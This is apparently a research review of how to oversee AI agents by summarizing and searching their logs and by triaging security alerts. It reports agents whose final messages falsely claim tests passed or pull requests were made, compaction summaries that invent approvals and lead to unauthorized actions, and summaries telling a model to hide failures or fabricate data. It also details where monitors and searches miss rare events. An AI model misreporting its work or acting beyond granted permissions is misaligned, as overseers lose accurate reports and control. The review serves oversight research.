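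OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.73 out of 1, just below the 0.75 that Iakovlev and colleagues treat as the threshold for a reliable reconstruction. The strongest models identified the main chain of failure almost perfectly but typically scored 0.7 to 0.8 on the timeline and on supporting their statements with evidence from the log. In the GPT-5.4 answers with the weakest evidence, the main faults were omitting or misreading the most important log entries.

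These results are encouraging for diagnosing service outages, but they are less informative about whether agents would report a single subtle warning sign. A large failure leaves traces throughout a log, the agents were given an incident to explain, and the synthetic logs lacked much of the unrelated activity of a real system. For an overseer, the evidence scores are probably a better guide than the diagnosis scores.

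Good summaries of large logs are also expensive. GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting cost $1.56 and took about seven minutes per log. If the million monthly sessions in the running example produced logs of that size, summarizing them would cost about $1.56 million a month. GPT-5.4 Mini at its lowest setting would cost about $60,000 a month, but it scored only 0.48. A company that chooses the cheaper model should expect more omissions, which it won't be able to spot from the summaries.

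### Fluent summaries of abnormal readings

Weak summaries can read well. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, used data from a project that monitors people with dementia at home. For each of 100 patient-days, a model wrote a summary of readings such as heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and movement. Fixed rules had already identified the vital signs that were out of range that day, for example a heart rate below 50 or above 90, and those that had stayed out of range for at least half an hour. The team then counted how many of these events each summary mentioned.

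They tried three kinds of input: the raw readings as text, precomputed statistics, and plots with the normal limits drawn in. The table gives some of the results. Another model rated the clarity of each summary from 1 to 5.

| Input | Model | Abnormal readings mentioned | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 4.00 |
| Raw readings | Gemma-3-27B | 2.1% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama-3-8B | 33.3% | 4.00 |
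| Statistics | Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 2.71 |

When given the raw readings, Llama-3-8B mentioned none of the abnormal values, yet its summaries tied for the highest clarity score in the test. They also scored higher than the summaries Gemini wrote from plots (0.57 to 0.38) on SummaC, a standard automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its source. A team that chose its summarizer by these measures could pick one that reports no abnormal readings. Anthropic's reviewers used a much better test when they compared summaries with the original exchanges, but they also gave each summary a single grade for completeness, which one missing line may hardly affect.

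Precomputing the statistics helped every text model. However, even the best result left out nearly two-thirds of the events, although the statistics explicitly marked abnormal values. Arithmetic was therefore only part of the problem. The models also failed to treat marked abnormalities as essential to include.

The effect of the plots is harder to judge because only Gemini 2.5 Pro received them, and it is a far stronger model than the others. It found all of the long-lasting abnormalities, but every score on that measure was a multiple of 20%, so there may have been as few as five. The scoring was also strict. A summary that gave a heart rate of 95 without calling it high would count as a miss, though many doctors would consider that rate normal. These details could change the exact percentages, but a summary that mentions no abnormalities would probably still score poorly.

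### Reports agents write about their own work

Developers who use coding agents often rely on the message the agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the raw logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions from developers working on their own projects. 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers used a model to split each final message into separate claims, then matched the claims to actions in the log, using file names and commands where they could and a model's judgment for the rest.

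On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The model that had split the messages into claims also tried to work out, from each message alone, which types of action the agent had taken. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20.

Much of this omission is inevitable. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Since the method matched each claim to at most one action, four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A claim such as "updated the tests" counted as one action even if it described ten edits. Many of the omitted actions were also file reads and searches that most developers wouldn't want reported, and a message that listed everything would be as long as the log. Low coverage is therefore not evidence that agents conceal things. Coverage was also nearly the same when the work turned out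 badly. Messages left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

An overseer needs to know which actions the messages leave out. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The share of these 1,148 that agents mention would be a much more useful measure than the share of all actions they mention.

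Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also studied what happens when an agent departs from its plan. They reduced the agent's stated plan, its log and its final message to sequences made up of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They measured how much of the message's sequence appeared in the plan in the same order, then subtracted how much of it appeared in the log in the same order. A positive result means the message resembles the plan more than what the agent did.

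When agents followed their plans exactly, their messages tended to be closer to the log. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and message made little difference. This is bad for oversight, because overseers would especially want to hear about actions the agent never announced. But the measure is coarse, because a typical message has only four claims to compare. A message can also follow the order of the plan and still report every result correctly, and nothing in the data shows that agents intend to mislead.

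Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also hoped to count false claims, using a model to judge whether the log supported each claim. They tested this model judge by checking 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The judge found support for 67% of the claims, compared with 36% for the human coder. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers drew no conclusions from the judge's figures.

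The model judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only text searches through the test files, not a test run. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, but the log contained no command to create one. The sample deliberately included different kinds of verdict, so these proportions don't apply to agents' claims in general. Still, the errors show that people need to validate a model judge before relying on it to check agents' reports.

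### Summaries an agent writes for itself

Agents also write summaries that people may never read. When a long session fills the context window, many agents replace most of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out an event, the agent no longer has it in context, and its final report will probably leave it out too. The agent may also act on errors in the summary.

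In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested this with synthetic tasks such as editing customer records and publishing reports. Chu checked each handoff summary against a separate record of what the agent had permission to do. On a fresh set of tasks, 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's stated an approval that the agent did not have. Another 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively, stated a restriction that did not exist. Two AI readers confirmed these errors, but they read only summaries that a rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Human readers who checked a small sample found more errors than the AI readers did.

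Many of the false approvals began when a summary left something out. In 18 of 42 cases, someone had given an approval and later withdrawn it. In one example, a colleague approved renaming a folder at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The agent's summary mentioned the approval and a condition attached to it, but not the withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs that continued from that summary. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent didn't rename the folder in any run.

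Across two sets of such cases, agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summary, 7 of 120 with the filler, and none with the full history. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 runs to 11 of 48. The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, removing them did not significantly change how often agents asked for confirmation.

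A small change to the agent's instructions prevented most of the invented restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining that only the rules or the user's request could create such a requirement. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Unauthorized actions did not change significantly, so this fix reduces needless caution but does not address the more dangerous error, false approvals. To prevent those, it is safer to keep current permissions in a record outside the summary and have software check each action against it. Adding the correct permissions to the summary helped only partly. In one set of tests, it reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 16 to 9 of 60.

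These were small models doing artificial tasks, but developers have seen related problems in their own systems. Chu cites an OpenAI report on compaction summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries during training and 0.27% of another's. Chu also cites a red-teaming study in which a misaligned coding agent could fabricate facts in its compaction summaries because nobody monitored them. A raw log should therefore include every handoff summary and the history it replaced, and the monitor should read both.

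### When a summary beats the raw material

Summaries can also help a reader notice errors. In a toy experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 100 example translations from each of 48 invented languages. Claude had to work out each language's grammar and summarize it for a much weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, which then judged whether new translations were correct. Gemma did better with the summary than with all 100 examples, and its accuracy reached 77% with the longer summaries. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not use the summary to translate but could use it to check translations, judging 64% correctly, compared with 51% when it had only a glossary.

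This is the best argument for summaries in oversight, where the reader may be less capable than the system that did the work. A hundred examples contain all the evidence, but a weak reader can't work out the rules from them. The experiment also supports keeping the raw material available alongside the summary. When Gemma had to produce translations, it got 43% right with the summary, 40% with the examples and 50% with both.

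Being good at a task did not make a model good at summarizing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly, yet its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did, while Opus's best summary helped as much as all 100. Developers should therefore test the summaries rather than assume that a capable model writes good ones.

However, grammar rules recur throughout the examples, while a red flag may occur only once. The incorrect translations broke each rule about as often as it came up in the examples, so a summary that left out a rare rule lost few points. The weaker summarizers were also worst at working out the rare exceptions. Opus was also trying to help its reader, which overseers can't assume of an agent that has something to hide. The experiment gives good reason to use summaries to understand what an agent was generally doing, but little evidence about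 whether they would include the one command that mattered.

### Building a summary that keeps rare events

The evidence favors having software organize the log before a model summarizes it. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviewed 145 papers on log analysis with language models. Many of the systems parse the log, converting raw messages into structured templates, but some work on raw or lightly cleaned logs.

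In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to organize the log first, using 3,694 log entries from a malware infection. Fixed queries picked out signs of an attack and grouped them, for instance by network address or user account. Given the relevant groups, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 found everything in the reference answers. When the models received raw log lines instead, only the first 158 lines fitted for Claude and 104 for DeepSeek, and recall fell to 50%. Those lines mostly recorded computers starting up, and the attacker's servers appeared only later. This was a single case, and cutting off the log is a very crude alternative to organizing it. Going through the whole log in batches would have avoided the cut-off, but the researchers estimated that this would have taken 192 model calls instead of eight.

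Queries can hide anomalies too. When Cadet and colleagues studied an attack on a company network, even the best models missed one step because the query for authentication records didn't cover it. The queries also compress thousands of events into ranked patterns. Ranking by frequency suits an analyst who wants the main pattern, but it puts a single odd event last. A query for oversight should therefore return the rarest values as well as the most common ones, along with a count of the values it left out.

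Software should also write some parts of the summary. In the dementia test, models ignored most of the abnormal values that the software had already marked. The software could easily have printed those values at the top of the page and left the model to describe the rest of the day. Software could do the same with totals, durations and counts in an agent's log, such as the amount of data sent to each outside address.

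For events that need judgment, a list is a better format than a story because a reader can check each entry against the log and a tester can count the missing ones. Both are much harder with a paragraph of prose. Cadet and colleagues, in their test on the company network, asked models to list every step as a separate entry with a time. The two best models listed 25 of the 26 steps and added no false ones. Weaker models still missed many steps in this format, and four of them listed only two to five of the 11 steps in the busiest five minutes.

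Models should read long logs in pieces. Dou and colleagues had models read the legal cases in chunks of 16,000 tokens and update the checklist after each chunk. Recall was 28.2 points higher than the average for the five best models' ordinary summaries. The gain was 36.6 points for settlements and 45.9 for related cases, two of the groups that the summaries had handled worst. Chunking was probably not the only reason, because the models also answered a separate question for each checklist item and didn't have to write a readable summary.

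But working chunk by chunk also produced many wrong entries. Once a mistake got into the checklist, it tended to stay there as later chunks were processed. The best chunk-by-chunk method scored 38.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 when it read whole cases and answered one question at a time. For red flags, higher recall is usually worth some extra false alarms, but only if something removes most of them before they reach a person. A second model could do this by checking each entry against the passage quoted with it. Keeping the entries from different chunks separate until that check would also stop an error in one chunk from spreading to others.

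Such thorough reading is too expensive for every session. The chunk-by-chunk method used nearly seven million tokens per case with one of the models. Dou and colleagues also built an agent that searched the documents and read selectively. It used 2.8 million tokens per case and scored 43.5, but its recall was lower, so it saved money partly by missing more. A company could keep the exhaustive method for sessions where an agent has access to customer data or live systems, and use a cheaper one for the rest.

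A pipeline that summarizes many sessions together should pass flagged entries up to the next level unchanged, each with its quotation and its place in the log, and have the model summarize only the rest. If one of an account's 20 sessions involved a stolen password file, that file would keep its own line even if the other 19 sessions were ordinary. Developers should also let the summary grow with the number of findings. In the toy experiment, longer summaries did not make the weak model worse at checking, although they eventually made it worse at translating. Copying passages instead of rewriting them also lets developers calibrate how many to keep.

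A separate model with access to the raw log is a better choice than the agent for writing the summary. It has no plan of its own to drift back to, and it can work from the overseer's list of red flags. It still has the other weaknesses of summarizing models, and comparing its summaries with the agent's on the same sessions would show how much using a separate model helps. The agent's own message is still useful as a set of claims to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if the log contains no such action. For example, "All tests pass" would appear next to the command that ran the tests, or next to a warning that the log contains no such command.

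Finally, each summary should state how much of the log its writer read. If a model read only the first 158 of 3,694 entries, readers need to know that before they treat a summary that mentions no anomalies as evidence that the session had none.

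## Searching logs for rare events

Overseers who don't want to depend on a summary can search the raw logs and read the top results. Suppose an overseer searches for sessions in which an agent copied credentials, and 24 of the 30 results are real cases. The precision is then 80%. The overseer can't calculate recall from these results, because it depends on how many real cases the search missed, which could be zero or 200.

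### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how far keyword search can mislead the people who use it. They studied STAIRS, an IBM search system that held almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers required at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results met this standard.

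Blair and Maron then looked for the documents the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a manageable random sample of the whole would have contained very few relevant documents. Instead, they drew random samples from the parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain many, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests they measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The true recall may have been lower, since they didn't count relevant documents in the parts they never sampled.

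The lawyers were careful. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again in a blind test, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent. Recall didn't clearly improve when the lawyers ran the searches themselves. On five requests they averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Much of the problem was vocabulary. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people who may have been to blame for it tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began "We all know why we're here". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing one device through the collection under five different names, and they stopped only because they ran out of time. An overseer should expect the same trouble when searching agents' logs, particularly if an agent describes a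 forbidden action in harmless terms.

### Keyword search

The size of the collection made things worse. Some single words matched more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added required words to shorten the list. A query finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of each word and the document contains it. If each of these events has a probability of 0.7 and they are all independent, a two-word query finds 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%, of the relevant documents, and a five-word query finds 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%. Earlier tests of keyword search had gone well, but they used collections of fewer than 760 documents.

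An overseer with too many hits should therefore divide them among readers, or sort them by account or date, before adding another required word. Alternative words widen a search, because a query for "accident" or "incident" finds more than a query for either alone. Salton (1986), who discussed the STAIRS study, noted that most text-retrieval systems let users add broader, narrower and related terms.

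Keyword search works best on text with a fixed form, such as a file path, a command or an error message. A UK AI Security Institute case study covered 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks. A search for the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" found it in 30% of one model's transcripts. The researchers knew to look for refusals because they had first read a sample of failed attempts. Such a search takes very little compute and can cover every log. Finding no matches is poor evidence that the event didn't happen, because the logs may describe it in different words.

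### Embedding search

Embedding search tries to find relevant passages even when they use different words from the query. A model converts the query and each passage into vectors, lists of up to about 4,000 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A search for "accident" could then find "unfortunate situation". Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested this by replacing words in a small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a standard keyword method, fell by more than 89%, while the score of the embedding model Qwen3 fell by 38.9%.

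However, the same researchers found that embedding models fail at some very easy searches. Their LIMIT dataset contains 50,000 short profiles listing what people like. Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect.

Weller and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to geometry. Suppose a search system must be able to return any group of k documents from a collection of n, with every correct document scoring at least 2γ higher than every incorrect one. The number of dimensions d, meaning the length of each vector, must then satisfy

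d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. The reason is that every group needs its own query vector, these vectors must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of them fit into a space of d dimensions. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, groups of 1,000 need at least 3,296 dimensions, but pairs need only 12. These are minimums, and real models need more. Still, an overseer looking for one or two sessions has much less to fear from this limit than someone who wants every document on a broad topic. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) is also reassuring about geometry. Its main result is that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

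The weak point seems to be converting the query into a vector. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed in 20 datasets and used the known answers to compute a near-ideal vector for each query. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly every dataset. Query vectors from real models rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. Training on similar queries didn't solve the problem. On LIMIT, one Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones.

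A multi-vector model, which keeps many vectors per passage and can match individual terms, scored 99.8% on the same new queries after training. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) also found that such models consistently beat single-vector ones on a harder benchmark. A team that wants embedding search for its logs should probably choose a multi-vector model, despite the extra storage, and run keyword search alongside it.

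An event's position in a passage also affects whether a search finds it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models on pairs of documents. One document repeated the name in the question but didn't contain the answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best models ranked the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. These were older models, and the researchers designed the documents to mislead them. But a log in which an agent copies a password file halfway through an ordinary repair closely resembles the second document. Splitting logs into short passages is an easy precaution.

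Once a system has computed the vectors for a log, each new query takes little computation. Embedding search is a good choice when the overseer doesn't know what words to expect, and the overseer may find terms for a keyword search in the passages it returns. But it always returns the closest passages, even if none is relevant, so a page of harmless results is weak evidence that nothing happened.

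### Asking a model about every transcript

The third option is to have a language model read everything. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents in a small version of LIMIT, it answered all 1,000 queries correctly. The best embedding model's recall in its top two results was below 60%. For full-length logs, current tools have a model answer the question about one transcript at a time. Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, can do this and then group the answers by theme, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. Inspect Scout runs similar prompts, called scanners. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used model-based tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

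This method can find events that take judgment to recognize, but it requires a lot of computation. At 100,000 tokens per session, answering one question about the running example's million sessions requires processing 100 billion tokens, and answering a later question requires processing them all again.

Reading every transcript doesn't guarantee high recall either. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built Inspect Scout scanners for four kinds of flaw in AI tests, ran each with two models, and compared the flags with human judgments. The table gives recall first, then precision.

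| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70%, 39% | 42%, 62% | 75%, 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 37% | 45%, 31% | 61%, 30% |
| Task open to guessing | 93%, 62% | 44%, 69% | 93%, 58% |
| Broken tools | 74%, 16% | 17%, 12% | 78%, 15% |

With the same prompt, recall on broken tools was 74% for one model and 17% for another. Accepting a flag from either model usually raised recall but also produced more false alarms. GPT-5.4's false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 16%, which would mean 30,000 to 160,000 false alarms a month in the running example.

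These recall figures are rough because each rests on between 10 and 62 confirmed cases, and the human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have led them to overlook the same flaws the scanners missed. Better recall may be possible, since Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize performance, and a stolen password file should be easier to recognize than an ambiguous answer format. They also found that asking about several things in one prompt confused some scanners, so combining questions to save money may lower recall.

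Other evaluations of these tools don't measure recall. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, used Docent to flag problems and checked some of the flags by hand. Precision was 87% for 49 flags on one benchmark and 100% for 31 on another. The check covered only precision because missed cases are much harder to find in long transcripts. Like STAIRS users forty years ago, users of the new tool don't know how much it misses.

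Insights Generator, a system from Scale AI, looks for patterns across many transcripts. Agents called Scouts read a sample and propose hypotheses, then agents called Investigators test each selected hypothesis on every transcript. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) gave the system's reports to six engineers who were trying to improve a spreadsheet-editing agent. The agent's success rate rose from 27.0% to 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for six engineers who had reports from a simpler system. On a harder benchmark, neither set of reports made much difference.

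This is good evidence that such reports help people fix common failures. They are less useful for rare ones, because an event that isn't in the Scouts' sample is unlikely to become a hypothesis. Manglik and colleagues scored each system's findings only against the combined findings of all the systems they tested, so a problem that every system missed didn't lower any system's score. An analysis cost about $44 on average for two benchmarks and about $174 for one with longer transcripts.

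### Steps that never happened

All these methods look for something present in the log, but some red flags are missing steps. An agent may delete a database without backing it up, or publish a report without asking for approval. A search for "did not make a backup" will find sessions where someone wrote about the omission but miss those where nobody noticed it.

To find sessions that skipped an expected step, an overseer can search for the step and list the sessions without it. For backups, the overseer would first find every session that deleted data, then remove those in which a backup command ran beforehand. Any backup that the search misses becomes a false alarm. Suppose 10,000 sessions deleted data and ten of them skipped the backup. A search with 95% recall would miss about 500 of the 9,990 real backups, so the overseer would get a list of about 510 sessions, only ten of which skipped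 the backup. It is worse if the search also matches an agent's statement that it made a backup, because it will then remove sessions in which the agent never made one. The search should therefore match both the command and its successful result.

Simple counts can also reveal missing steps. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, the model that kept refusing made almost no calls to its two main working tools on seven of ten unsolved tasks. Instead, it called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit refusals.

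Comparing sessions may help when nobody knows which step to expect. Transluce describes a Docent workflow that compares a failed run with successful runs of the same task. An overseer could use it to look for steps that appear only in the successful runs. This requires several sessions with similar tasks, so it won't help with a one-off job.

A model can also detect a missing step if it has a description of the agent's task. In one of Mohl and colleagues' transcripts, the task was to run three scripts and report the labels on the resulting plot. The agent read the labels from the plotting code instead. The Claude scanner flagged the session and reported that the agent had never run the scripts, which the task instructions listed by name.

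### What 200 sessions can reveal

Many teams begin by reading some transcripts to find out what to search for. This works well for common problems. If 30% of sessions contain refusals, ten random transcripts have a 97% chance of including at least one. For an event that occurs once in 50,000 sessions, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^200 ≈ 0.4%

At ten minutes per session, reading that sample takes about 33 hours. A reader would need about 34,700 sessions for an even chance of seeing the event, and about 150,000, or 25,000 hours of reading, for a 95% chance. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a flaw rate above 5%, but a rate just below that would still mean nearly 50,000 affected sessions in a million.

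The odds improve if the overseer samples where red flags are more likely, as Blair and Maron did. Suppose 10,000 of the million sessions involved credentials, and ten of the 20 red flags were among them. A sample of 200 from those sessions would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. It would have no chance of including the other ten. The overseer should therefore still read some of the sessions that the search left out, as in an elusion test.

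## Triaging alerts in security operations centers

A search finds a rare event only if an overseer thinks to look for it. Security operations centers (SOCs) are teams that need to hear about attacks while they are happening, so they run detectors around the clock and have people check the alerts. They have long had to sort real attacks from a much larger number of false alarms, and many now use language models for part of the work. Their experience is useful to anyone deciding which AI agent sessions a person will read.

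### From detector to analyst

Laptops, servers and network equipment send their logs to a central system, which stores them and raises an alert when a detection rule matches. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that teams tune many rules for broad coverage, so the rules often match activity that looks suspicious but is legitimate in that organization. Someone has to check the local context to tell whether the activity is legitimate.

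First-line, or tier-1, analysts triage the alerts. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes this work based on team members' experience as entry-level analysts in a university's SOC. An analyst claims an alert, reads its details, looks up the addresses and domains in several separate tools, and writes down the findings. The analyst then either closes the alert as a false alarm or escalates it to tier 2, where more experienced staff with wider access investigate further.

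Closing an alert is harder to correct than escalating it, because an escalated alert gets a second look and a closed one may never be reviewed again. The least experienced staff, who at this university were students, decide which alerts to close. SOCs are now handing that decision to language models.

### Alerts that nobody investigates

Most current figures on alert volume come from companies that sell AI tools to SOCs and benefit if the problem looks large. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by Prophet Security, one such vendor. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) covers the company's survey from the year before. TechSpective covered a survey that the Ponemon Institute ran for the vendor Crogl, and Techzine covered one by the vendor Vectra AI. SANS, which sells security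 training, also runs an annual survey.

| Survey | Alerts a day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2026 (vendor) | Median about 100, mean near 1,000 | 28% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 (vendor) | Mean 960 | 40% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 (vendor-sponsored) | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI (vendor) | 2,992, down from 3,832 a year earlier | 63% |
| SANS, 2025 (training company) | Not given | Nearly half |

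The word "investigated" probably has different meanings in these surveys. In the Ponemon survey, seven people investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts a day, or about 229 each. That leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day, while the median investigation in Prophet's 2026 survey takes about 45 minutes. Staff may have only glanced at many of the alerts counted as investigated.

In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to involve a risk of exposed data, downtime or disruption to the business. In the same survey, 40% said they had turned off a detection rule, or might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. Counts of unread alerts don't include events that a disabled rule would have caught.

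Security analysts complained about false alarms before language models existed. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic put "99% false positives" in the title of their 2022 study of SOC analysts' views, and Axelsson's base-rate arithmetic shows how even good detectors can produce such a figure. In what researchers call alert fatigue, analysts who face more alerts than they can handle become stressed, leave their jobs and overlook real incidents.

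Automated triage should therefore be compared with current practice. If a team left 28% of its alerts unread at random, it would miss 28% of the alerts that came from attacks. Real teams probably do better because they read the most worrying alerts first, but they still leave some unread, so a model could miss some attacks and be an improvement.

### The Oslo experiment

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested whether language models could do the initial review of security alerts, and how much their verdicts depended on the evidence they received. The researchers work at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

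The researchers took two half-hour sets of logs from one web server in a public dataset. The first covered an attack in which someone probed the server, tried many passwords and attempted to get in, while the second covered a period with no attack. They then invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", to imitate a machine-learning detector that flags unusual activity without an explanation.

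Each model received the alert and an overview of the network logs, which gave the number of events and alerts, the most common types of alert, and the busiest source and destination addresses. In the baseline test, the model had to classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain from this material alone.

The full workflow added three steps before the verdict. The model first planned an investigation by choosing up to four predefined queries, such as one listing the web pages involved in alerts. It could also write one query of its own, and it had to choose keywords for searching the server's text logs. Ordinary software then ran the queries and returned at most five rows for each. The same model summarized the results in a separate call. In a final call, it used that summary to give a verdict or request one more round of investigation.

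Four small, inexpensive models each did this 100 times on both sets of logs. The table gives the percentage of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, full workflow | No attack, full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
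| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

No model identified the attack from the overview alone, but with the workflow they identified it in 93% of runs on average. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the baseline models wrongly called the attack benign, but their figures show that 66% of the baseline verdicts were "uncertain". In a SOC that has a person review uncertain alerts, GPT-5-mini would have sent the attack to that person in every baseline run, while Gemma would have closed it every time.

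The overview given to the baseline models summarized network events but left out the login records. In one of the workflow's sample outputs, the main sign of the attack is 286 failed logins to a single account. The overview didn't include these failures, so "uncertain" was the right answer for the baseline models to give.

GPT-5-mini was the best model on the attack and the least useful on the quiet logs. It marked all 100 quiet runs uncertain, even though it had asked for a second round of investigation in 98 of them. A SOC that sent its uncertain alerts to people would have saved no work. Closing them instead would have been correct every time in the workflow test, but the model also marked the real attack uncertain in all 100 runs when it had only the overview. Its "uncertain" seems to have meant that it had seen no proof either way, so closing those alerts would lose any attack the queries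 missed.

The experiment covered one attack scenario from one dataset, with an alert the researchers made up. The 100 runs repeated the same two half-hours, so they show how consistent each model was but reveal very little about other attacks. This attack was also easy to find, because guessing passwords leaves hundreds of similar lines and the planning prompt specifically told the model to consider repeated login failures. A single suspicious line might not make it into the five rows that each query returned, or into the summary that the final call depended on. The result is good evidence that a model needs access to the logs before it judges an alert, but it isn't an estimate of how many attacks such a system would catch.

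### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

Tsegai and colleagues ran a larger test in which the models had to decide for themselves what to look up. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SOC system and took a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigated each alert using five common agent designs, then a sixth called AIDA that the researchers built after studying the first five. These counts follow from their published rates:

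| Design | Attack alerts escalated, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with up to three searches | 134 | 1 |
| Searching step by step | 109 | 15 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 103 | 3 |
| Reviewing its own decision | 110 | 65 |
| Answering its own checking questions | 67 | 69 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 |

Of the first five designs, the simplest did best, but it still closed 40% of the attack alerts. When the agent reviewed its own decisions, it fixed 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones, usually without looking up anything new.

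Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but 30.3% when at least one returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour. But because most alerts are harmless, closing them after an empty search is usually correct, and the habit looks fine until someone counts the attacks separately. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, which is the reverse of what a SOC should want.

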